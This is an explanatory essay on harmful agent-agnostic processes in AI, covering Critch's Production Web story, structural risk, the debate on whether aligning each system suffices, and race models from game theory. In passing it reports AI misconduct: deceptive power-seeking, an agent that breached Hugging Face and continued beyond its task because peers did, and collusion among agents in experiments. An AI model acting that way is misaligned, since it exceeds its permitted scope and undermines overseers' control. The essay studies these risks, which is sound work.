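# Interventions aimed at harmful processes rather than at individual AI systems

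## What is a harmful process, as opposed to a harmful AI system?

An agent-agnostic process is a pattern in a group that continues regardless of which members carry out its steps. The members can be people, companies, governments or AI systems. A traffic jam, for example, may last all afternoon even though every car that was in it at noon has left.

Some dangers from AI may come from a process rather than from any one system. Most research on AI safety concerns single-system alignment, which means making one AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. But suppose that harm comes from competition among many companies, each of which hands more decisions to machines because its rivals do. Repairing or switching off one system then changes very little, because another company's system takes over the work. Process-level interventions are meant for such cases, and change the rules, rewards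 or structure under which many actors operate rather than the design of one actor.

The term comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes several futures in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. "Multipolar" refers to a world with many powerful actors.

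### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted for a moment, the rest keep going, and the straggler soon takes steps to catch up. The process is robust, meaning that it returns to its course after a disturbance. The people at the front, who choose the route, may also drop back while others take their place, and the group still arrives. The process is therefore agent-agnostic, meaning that somebody has to lead and others have to follow, but it does not matter who fills each role.

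A process can have one of these properties without the other. If a stubborn founder brings a company back to its original plan after every setback, the company is robust, but only while the founder stays. Anybody can pass on a chain letter, but it dies out once enough recipients throw it away. A process with both properties is hard to stop because it survives both disturbances and changes of personnel.

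In Critch's example of the walk, someone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to change plans than to hold that person back. Critch suspects that the same is true of some processes by which AI could lead to catastrophe. On this view, aligning or shutting down individual systems would not avert them, and might even be harder than changing the structure around all the systems. Critch does not try to prove this, and the restaurant example shows only that such cases exist.

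Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, later explained it in terms of roles. He said that understanding a market this way means asking whether it has monopolies, where regulation fits in and whether unions exist. The answers explain much more about the market than what a particular firm may or may not do.

### The Production Web, told twice

The main illustration is a piece of fiction that Critch calls the Production Web and tells several times with the parts recast.

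In the management-first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing software firms use it to build "management assistants". The assistants read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies in nearly every industry automate layers of management, sometimes up to the chief executive, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies close deals fastest. A group of them in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing trade increasingly with one another, until they no longer need outside suppliers. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all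 their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

Few people object, since goods are cheap and plentiful. Banks run by humans are too slow for the automated companies, so the companies pay each other in digital currencies and auditors lose track of the payments. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely keep them content. Courts can do little, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' aims no longer match human interests, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to daily life for anyone to shut them down. The companies keep producing and gradually use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

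In the engineering-first version, the original product is a coding assistant. Engineers automate their own work before managers automate theirs, and companies use the coding software to build automated negotiators for their deals. Later, one company develops a "manager assistant" that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. The rest of the story is the same as before.

Swapping the roles changes which profession is automated first and which software gives orders to which. In both stories, automation increases and human control decreases, because a company that automates gains on one that does not. A law protecting managers' jobs, or the recall of a faulty management assistant, might therefore only turn the first story into the second. In a third version, the banks automate themselves instead of losing the business, and countries with strict rules loosen them or fall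 behind, but the ending is the same.

With the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Critch later reduced the story to its mechanism. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of risks that AI poses to whole societies, count four steps:

1. AI spreads at a time when it helps its users.
2. Institutions hand control to it bit by bit. They do so to work faster internally, and to trade faster by dealing with other automated institutions.
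3. People fail to agree on when, and by how much, to slow down.
4. The automated companies come to buy from and sell to one another, so that neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being.

The two pressures in the second step compound each other. A slow company loses customers to cheaper rivals, and it also loses business partners who prefer a faster counterpart. The story could most easily have gone differently at the third step, because until then people could still stop the process and needed only to agree to do so. The Production Web is fiction, so it can show how such a process would work but not how likely one is.

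### The control loop behind the story

Critch argues that when a process is robust, some control loop is probably keeping it so. A control loop is a feedback mechanism that pushes a process back on course when something disturbs it, as a thermostat does when somebody opens a window. In the Production Web, the feedback is competitive pressure to produce. If one company requires a person to approve every large contract, its deals take longer and cost more. Customers and partners go elsewhere, and the company either drops the rule or shrinks. Either way, the share of business that runs without human approval starts rising again.

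This loop responds only to speed and cost, so it makes no difference whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. Critch sees the concept as practically valuable because someone who has found the loop can predict the general outcome, and look for ways to change it, without knowing the path in detail.

A milder form of the loop appears in descriptions of today's AI industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may lose ground to firms that put speed first, and companies have less reason to make that investment when the harm falls on outsiders, arrives late or is hard to trace. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected companies to release models even when their own staff think outsized harm is likely. Both are judgements about incentives, and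 neither includes an estimate of how much business a careful company loses.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the idea beyond companies to the economy, culture and the state at once. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as machines replace people in work, decisions and institutions, without any AI seizing power. On this account, decision-makers who resist the replacement eventually give way to those who do not. The loss can continue even if every AI system follows its instructions.

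The least certain part of this is how strong the loop would be. An otherwise admiring reviewer of Critch's essay objected that its scenarios assume an economy that always makes the most efficient change available, whereas large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds them back, and so picture a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička points out that people have often organised against a technology or changed its course.

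Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer "not necessarily", because companies that profit from automation would spend part of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion. This is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't prove that resistance would fail. It seems safest to treat competitive pressure as a real tendency of unknown strength, which opposing feedback can weaken.

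### Why prevention is a problem of design

In Critch's view, whether a harmful process arises depends on the structure of the interaction between the participants. Critch therefore calls prevention a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which people pursuing their own ends produce a good result, even though the rule-maker doesn't know their private preferences or information. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 economics prize for laying its foundations. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), economists have used it to identify efficient trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and voting procedures.

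A sealed-bid auction shows the method. If the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, everybody has a reason to bid less than the object is worth to them. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, bidding low no longer reduces the price the winner pays, and only adds the risk of losing the object at a price the bidder would gladly have paid. Bidding what the object is worth to them becomes the best policy for everyone, without the auctioneer having to make anybody more honest.

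For AI, the task is to find rules under which companies don't lose out by being careful. The rules have to work even if some companies care little about safety and the regulator doesn't know what each company privately believes about its own systems. Critch's essay does not supply such rules. It leaves open how much competitive pressure an industry can tolerate, and what would persuade people in the industry that a new arrangement is more cooperative. Another question is who has the authority to write the rules, which is easier to settle within one country than between several.

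### Structural risk

Two years before Critch's essay, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described much the same problem in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They observed that people usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it unethically. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which comes from the environment and incentives that lead competent and well-meaning people towards harmful choices. Changing one actor's behaviour would often barely change the level of risk. They suggest that after an avalanche, it can be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set the snow moving.

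Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's railways contributed to it even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them. On this view, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

In a more recent case that directly involves AI, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that better engineering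 might have helped but would not have removed these incentives.

Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, uses this category in its plan for preventing severe harm, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan defines a harm as structural if it arises among several people, organisations or AI systems and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. One example is the gradual transfer of political and economic responsibilities to AI, for which the plan cites Critch. Shah, Irpan and colleagues leave structural risks out of the plan because these often require new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to create alone. They add that better alignment techniques would at least make it easier to carry out whatever solutions society chooses.

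### Processes, accidents and machines with goals

An accident is usually brief, and a more capable or better-tested system would have avoided it. A harmful process can run for years while every product works as advertised. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two partly by duration, since a structural cause lasts long enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it.

Harmful processes differ more sharply from goal-directed AI systems. Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people do not share and deliberately takes power from them to achieve it. The harm then comes from a single system, and engineers can in principle examine it, find the fault and retrain it or turn it off. Competitive pressure has no goal or plan, and nobody can find it by inspecting a model, because it lies in the relations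 between companies. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a manifesto on the safety of interacting AI agents, similarly classifies scheming as a risk of a single agent and cascades as a risk of a whole population of agents. Critch advises against thinking of these processes as agents, because doing so adds more confusion than it removes.

The usual definition of alignment is also limited to individual systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines it as an individual AI system acting according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it serves. Critch and Russell call this single/single delegation, with one human and one machine. They contrast it with multi/multi delegation, in which many people rely on many systems and each system may undo the work of the others. Researchers disagree about whether aligning every system would prevent the harm.

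These labels describe causes, and one event can have several. Critch gives the example of two countries that deter each other with threats of all-out retaliation, until a faulty warning system sets off a war. The war is an accident, and a more reliable detector would have made it less likely. It is also the result of a process, because the malfunction would have killed nobody if the two countries had not been threatening each other. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, goes further and treats structure as a perspective on any risk. On that view, asking what proportion of AI risk is structural makes little sense. For choosing between remedies, it is more useful to ask how much a change of incentives would reduce a given danger, compared with other measures.

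Some agent-agnostic processes are protective rather than harmful. Critch endorses a proposal for a market in which regulators compete to offer solutions to AI risks, so that oversight keeps pace with the technology no matter who provides it. Critch also points to what social scientists call high-reliability organisations, which have learned to run hazardous operations with very few failures. Their routines and feedback keep them safe no matter who is on shift. Interventions can therefore aim to build protective processes as well as weaken harmful ones.

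### Where the remedies act

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The existing remedies are partial, and they act on the rewards, inputs, interactions or information in the process, or on the power to stop it.

- Changing the rewards of competition, for instance through legal liability, alters the payoffs: what a company gains or loses from caution, given what its rivals choose.
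- Agreements between rivals act on their interaction, since a company can slow down at less cost if its competitors slow down too.
- Regulatory chokepoints act on inputs, because a government that controls a scarce necessity such as advanced chips can limit what everyone builds with it.
- Cooperative AI and multi-principal alignment also act on interactions, by designing systems that reach better joint outcomes when interests partly conflict and that can serve several people whose wishes differ.
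- Measuring how many decisions people have delegated to machines acts on information, so that a society can notice the handover while it is still reversible.
- Human veto points act on the power to stop, by giving a person or body the chance to block an action before it takes effect.

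## Would it be enough to align every AI system?

Critch thinks that people could lose control even if every company in the Production Web, his story of automated firms that gradually crowd people out, had AI that did what its owners wanted. Several alignment researchers disagreed when the essay appeared in 2021, and the discussion beneath it covers much of what has been disputed in later papers.

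On the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its user wants. Such a system can still fail at the task, and what the user wants may be foolish or bad for other people.

### Does the story need disobedient machines?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, opened the discussion by saying that the companies' AI systems in the story do not serve their users and owners. On this reading, the disaster is an ordinary failure to align individual systems that happens in many places at once.

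Christiano pressed the same point by asking when an aligned company would start using its proceeds against its shareholders' interests. Such a company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But if food or oxygen ran short, its AI should work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for the factories. An aligned chief executive that saw a catastrophe coming should also tell the board, since the board would want to know.

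Critch's answer describes how a company's board might stop hearing from its automated chief executive. At first the system meets the directors regularly, which keeps its decisions close to their wishes but slows the company down. When rivals pull ahead, the directors tell the system to hold fewer meetings. It warns that its decisions will fit their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they never manage to agree on it.

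Christiano did not accept that such a system is aligned. Christiano considers an AI that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent, along with an AI that takes its owner's property and won't return it on request. An aligned assistant could work quickly and unsupervised and still hand everything back when asked. Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the check-ins take. If a small team can do them in a few days, a system that skips them starts out only slightly misaligned. If they take a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

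Some of this disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero, while 1 stays at 1. Whether small faults multiply like this depends on whether anybody can correct them. An AI that gets 0.01% of its decisions wrong makes about a hundred mistakes in a million decisions. Its owner can tolerate that if each mistake is reversible, but not if each one makes the next harder to notice.

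Critch also asked whether the critics had found a particular misaligned decision in the story or had inferred misalignment from the bad ending. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, turns this question into a general objection. If every harmful outcome counts as proof of misalignment, nobody could show that aligned AI had caused harm. Großmann would judge a system against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. This is a fair demand, but Christiano's position can meet it, because an inspector could check long before any disaster whether an AI returns property on request or hides a lethal consequence from its owner.

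### How much does it cost to look after people?

Aligned companies might still lose to ruthless ones if caring for people were expensive. Christiano argued that it costs little, using an example about saving. In the example, the average person reinvests 99% of their income, while someone who spends more on living well reinvests 95%. Christiano estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is even smaller in the simplest model, where all wealth earns the same return and grows in proportion to the fraction its owner reinvests. In that model, the person keeps 10,000 to the power of −0.04/0.99, or about 69%, of their original share. They would also be thousands of times richer than before.

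Critch agreed that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could give a decisive advantage early on. In Critch's example, two cultures want to preserve human values. A faction in one of them starts to put efficiency first, too gradually to alarm either culture's leaders. The faction's automated companies make its culture richer, and the other culture copies the faction to keep up.

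Christiano asked why the faction would get ahead, when people who care about human flourishing can invest for the future too. Critch replied that the productive parts of the two cultures would cooperate with each other better than the cultures themselves do. Christiano doubted this as well, because an American manufacturer that gives its know-how to Chinese rivals does worse than one that charges for it, and charging is also what benefits America. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But two companies that faithfully served their shareholders could make the same deal, so this part of Critch's argument remains poorly supported.

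Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought that governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that uncontrolled competition was going to kill them too. These powers are also few enough to bargain with one another. Shulman concluded that reasonably effective alignment would remove a large majority of the risk. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that a race between cultures would end in human extinction this century, compared with roughly 3% at most for a single power taking over the world. Both figures were personal judgements, not model outputs.

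### Two failures in one story

Soon after Critch's essay, Christiano published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Its title presents the problem as a failure of alignment, while Critch's essay presents it as a failure in how the actors interact. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, thought both sides were partly right. In his view, each story depends on both failures, and neither story would be very plausible if people made either failure much less severe.

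If a disaster requires both misalignment and a failure to coordinate, its probability is the chance of misalignment multiplied by the chance that people then fail to coordinate. Halving either number halves the result, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easier to reduce. For technical research, Shah guessed that one additional researcher would achieve more in alignment, but offered no calculation and referred readers to the exchange with Christiano. Shah also thought it mattered more which of the two topics a researcher found more interesting.

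Christiano had the same preference because companies in the story accept poorly aligned AI for its greater capability. If alignment reduced performance less, they would sacrifice less alignment under pressure. Critch drew the opposite conclusion because companies already want obedient products and will pay for alignment research, while hardly anybody is paid to work out how automated companies or countries could reach agreements. Critch wasn't asking existing alignment researchers to stop, and described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, which takes skill at both cooperation and alignment to solve.

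### The argument that institutions need people

Shah's reasoning fails if a disaster can happen without any misaligned AI, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it can. They apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, asking how far the economy, culture and the state give people what they want.

People influence these institutions openly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also have influence simply because the institutions can't run without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is equivalent to about 70% of national income. A customer can get a coffee even if nobody supplying it cares about them, because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages and the customer has earned a wage too.

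AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. If AI does the complex work too, households would no longer get most of their income from wages, and strikes would put little pressure on employers who can do without the strikers. The change also speeds itself up, because companies and workers have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon have, and they then depend on AI more.

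The state changes along with the economy. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less need of its citizens' work, and so less reason to give them a say. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst governments in history relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic needs. An automated state might not have this limit. It could also use AI to shape what its citizens believe, while machines took over more of their culture and even their companionship. Both changes would make it harder for citizens to organise.

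Kulveit and colleagues think that a remedy confined to one institution may fail. Institutions might correct one another, for instance if voters taxed automated companies and shared out the money. But the companies can also spend money on political influence, which can earn them still more wealth.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on dividends or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. They add that without an unprecedented redistribution of income, a fall in labour's share would also reduce what households can buy. They propose research on how to protect human influence, how to estimate how much of it people have lost, and how whole civilisations of interacting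 people and machines behave. The first comes closest to a remedy.

Christiano's saving example is a serious objection to the case for absolute disempowerment, because a family with even a tiny stake in an enormously larger economy could still buy food. Most people would have to own nothing to begin with or lose what they own. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues therefore relies heavily on the possibility that the state might stop protecting people's property once it no longer depends on its citizens. They have a stronger case for relative disempowerment, which doesn't require confiscation.

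Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different objection. They regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects pass through people and institutions, which leaves room to adjust. Großmann agrees that institutions mediate AI's effects, but replies that they also adapt to new capabilities and incentives, and can create new dangers as they do. Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios leave out organised opposition also applies here.

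### Two firms with obedient AI

A hypothetical case shows how obedient AI can leave its owners worse off. Two insurers use AI to decide on claims. Both systems are honest, follow instructions and give back control whenever their owners ask. They occasionally reject a sick customer's claim for a bad reason, so each owner has an employee read every rejection before it goes out. Both owners care about this check and would be ashamed to run a company without it, but it takes two days and costs money.

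One owner realises that without the readers the company could lower its premiums and win customers from the other. The AI warns that some wrongful rejections will get through, but the owner decides the growth is worth it and gives the order. The second owner starts to lose customers and does the same. Premiums are now equally low at both companies, the customers divide between them as before, and neither makes more profit than at the start, while the wrongful rejections continue. Both owners would like to return to the old arrangement, but whichever one brings back the readers first will lose customers.

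Neither AI has failed any test that Christiano proposed. Better training would not help unless the developer taught the AI to refuse the order, and then the owner might buy a different AI. The harm is modest, though, and customers get cheaper insurance. For a catastrophe, the same thing would have to happen across many industries, and something would have to stop people from reversing it.

### Would the advisers arrange a truce?

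Since both systems are aligned, they should tell their owners where the price war will end. They could also draft a contract under which each insurer keeps its readers as long as the other does, with an auditor and a penalty for cheating. Kosoy went further and suggested that people could leave the design of cooperative AI to AI systems that are already aligned. In the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast from 2025, American and Chinese systems jointly design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between them.

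The first obstacle for the insurers may be antitrust law, which Critch mentions as one reason why boards fail to bargain. An agreement between competitors to keep a costly practice can look a lot like an agreement to keep prices high. A new insurer that never signed the contract could also undercut them both. The contract also has to define a proper review, and an employee who approves 500 rejections an hour might satisfy its wording. If one company would save more than the other by dropping the readers, it may demand compensation for keeping them, while each side waits for the other to give in.

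Bargaining could also go wrong because the AI advisers are bad at it. A participant in the discussion under Critch's essay described two governments whose honest, mostly aligned AI systems mistakenly persuade them that hair-trigger military threats are safe, which leads to war. Shulman thought this unlikely, because an AI powerful enough to run a country's nuclear forces should be able to predict such a disaster. The other participant answered that leaders might trust a system with war because it had done well at other things. Alignment in Christiano's sense doesn't rule out such mistakes, since it concerns only what a system is trying to do.

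Some AI advisers may not be free to give the advice people need. In a later online discussion of gradual disempowerment, a commenter imagined a citizen asking a wise and harmless AI what to do. The AI agrees that the government needs massive reform, but says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and some of its overseers work for the government.

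The insurers' customers have no part in the negotiations. The truce is possible only because both owners happen to dislike wrongful rejections. If they didn't care, their perfectly aligned advisers would have nothing to warn them about, and might help them agree to drop the readers together.

### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Großmann's answer is that alignment "does not compose". Developers may establish it for one system, but they have to establish it again for a group of systems, and again for the society in which the group operates. Großmann collects several recent experiments in support:

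- Shen and colleagues built teams and single agents from models trained to follow the written principles of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The teams were better at reaching business goals, but their solutions scored worse on ethics.
- De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion. Pressure to conform could push a whole population of agents to the opposite opinion.
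- Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal. When the agents could talk privately, some began to pursue conflicting goals and the group did worse, although talk of collusion did not always lead to collusion.

These results show that one agent's good behaviour is weak evidence of how a group will behave, but not that perfectly aligned agents would do harm together. Großmann concedes that none of the studies established that its agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, and each study measured something different as "alignment". Christiano could reasonably reply that the experiments exposed flaws in the individual agents that appeared only when the agents interacted.

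An incident from 2026 fits both interpretations. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classed the attack as misalignment. Großmann recounts that one agent noted that the attack went beyond what its task intended. It also noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were "doing it", and concluded that it should continue. A better-aligned agent would have stopped, but this agent might also have stopped if the others had.

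In Großmann's example, a predictive policing program does its assigned job throughout. It sends more officers to one district, where they record more crime because more of them are there to see it. The new records lead the program to send still more officers. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can keep escalating even if the officers accurately record the crime rate wherever they go. The fault lies in using the program's own results as evidence.

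### Why alignment may still come first

Alignment remains just as urgent, because process-level interventions assume that somebody can make AI systems comply with the new rules. A company that can't control its AI can't guarantee that it will follow them, and a regulator that uses AI to inspect companies needs to be able to trust that AI too. The most dangerous case is a misaligned system more capable than the people overseeing it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that such a system would have reason to seek power whatever its final goal, because power helps with almost any goal. If it succeeded, there might be nobody left to repair the rules, whereas a slow process at least leaves time to notice a mistake.

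The incident at Hugging Face also weakens Critch's argument that companies will take care of alignment because they want obedient products. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want its agents to stay within their task, but its agents didn't. Christiano had made the same point about the Production Web, where rich companies try to control their systems and fail.

However, successful alignment could make AI easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a dictator can't make much use of an AI that ignores orders. Reliable obedience removes this obstacle, and they find that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. They think some forms of alignment could in principle avoid this effect, but that safety will also depend on other measures, especially good governance. Alignment may therefore be the most urgent task, but rules about who is allowed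 to give the orders may need to be in place before it succeeds.

### What each approach can repair

Alignment can fix a system that lies to its owner, pursues a goal of its own or refuses to give back control. Taxes and treaties can't remove these faults from a model, but rules can give developers more time and more reason to find them. Alignment also helps with competition between owners to the extent that it reduces the disadvantage of being cautious, and it can give owners who want a truce honest forecasts and competent negotiators.

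Aligning every AI system can't give an owner a reason to care about people outside the company, make a third insurer sign the contract, or restore the bargaining power of workers nobody needs to hire. These problems concern law, property and political representation, and they would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Changing the rules can address them, provided that the rule-makers still depend on the public and act before the companies become too powerful to regulate.

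## How can the rewards of competition be changed so that caution pays?

Even if a government cannot make companies care about outsiders, it can change how much they lose by being cautious. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out how large that change has to be.

Suppose two developers are each about to release a new AI system. Each can choose care, which means finishing the safety tests, or haste, which means skipping most of them to reach the market first. The table gives one developer's payoff in arbitrary units, and the rival's payoffs follow the same pattern.

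| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Developer is hasty | 5 | 2 |

Haste brings a developer 5 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a hasty one. Haste therefore dominates care, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers choose it and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

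Replacing one of the developers changes the outcome only if the newcomer values care for its own sake, by more than 1 unit when its rival is hasty. Any other newcomer would make the same choice as the developer it replaced, because it faces the same four payoffs. A newcomer that did value care this much would stay careful, but it would earn 1 from the market while its hasty rival earned 5, and it might not be able to afford that for long.

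The table also leaves out everyone but the two developers. If each hasty release did 10 units of harm to the public, none of these numbers would change.

### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a regulator fines hasty developers. If the chance of detection is p and the fine is F, the expected penalty for haste is pF.

- **Below 1**, the trap remains, because haste still pays better against either kind of rival.
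- **Between 1 and 2**, each developer wants to do the opposite of the other. Haste still brings more than 3 against a careful rival, but less than 1 against a hasty one.
- **Above 2**, care dominates.

In the middle range, the developers may settle into one being careful and the other careless. If they have to choose without knowing each other's plans, an expected penalty of 1.5 leads each to be careful half the time. At least one of them is then careless in three cases out of four, so the penalty offers little protection if a single careless release can cause a disaster.

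If the regulator catches 25% of cases, the fine must exceed 8, four times the 2 that a developer gains by rushing when its rival is careful. If the regulator catches only 5%, the fine must exceed 40. But a company can't pay more than it owns. One with assets of 6 can lose at most 6, so at 25% detection its expected penalty is at most 1.5, however large the fine set by law.

A subsidy of more than 2 for careful developers would have the same effect as the fine. The regulator would still have to check who had been careful, and taxpayers would have to pay every developer that was.

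A rule could instead reduce the prize by making a hasty winner share its profits, so that it kept 2.5 rather than 5. A developer with a careful rival would then have no reason to rush, but one with a hasty rival would still rush, because it would get 2 rather than 1. Mutual care and mutual haste would both be stable, so the result would depend on what each developer expected the other to do. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the contest between states to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, already has this form, which they call a trust dilemma.

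Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of that contest. They argue that the winner would face catastrophic risks too and might not dominate the losers, and that a country can influence whether its opponent races. The original table seems more accurate for companies, at least while the harm falls mainly on others.

### More teams and more information

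Because real developers can be careful to different degrees, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each of n teams choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Each team also has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

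For instance, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1. It loses to a team with capability 0.6 that cuts its safety to 0.3 and so scores 0.3. The winner then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

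If nobody knows any team's capability, a team that slightly cuts its safety level, s, raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if that figure is 1 or more. The probability of disaster is then 1 − s.

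With μ = 2 and enmity at its maximum, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting corners. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

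Information about who is ahead is harmful for a related reason. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. AI companies publish test scores for their models, so they are probably closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. A regulator could still collect information about safety practices, since the finding doesn't cover it.

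With five teams and no information, halving enmity lowers the risk from 60% to 20%. Sharing profits or merging projects might reduce enmity in this sense.

The model's main weakness is that a team can never lose more from a disaster than it would gain from a safe success. That may be roughly true for a company, which can at worst go bankrupt, but the rest of the world could lose far more.

### When a disaster costs more than winning is worth

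A more recent model removes this limit. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The team comes mainly from the Belgian university KU Leuven and includes two members of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. A pausing state that wins does so safely. The model has four parameters:

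- **The capability gap** is the lead of the front-runner over the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage** (W) runs from 0, where the loser shares all the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control** (C) is a multiple of the value of a safe win, and both states bear it.
- **Technological uncertainty** (σ) describes how far a lead in capability fails to guarantee victory.

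Roussel and colleagues find four outcomes, depending on these values. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same. In "Subversion" the front-runner pauses, while the laggard races to try to overtake it.

A state with a pausing rival prefers to pause as well if

C ≥ W × L × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.15 − 1,

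where L is its chance of losing if both pause, and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. A larger prize or a worse starting position therefore makes a state willing to race despite a costlier disaster. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced.

In a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), evenly matched states both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they need trust to pause, and above 8.9 each pauses regardless. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

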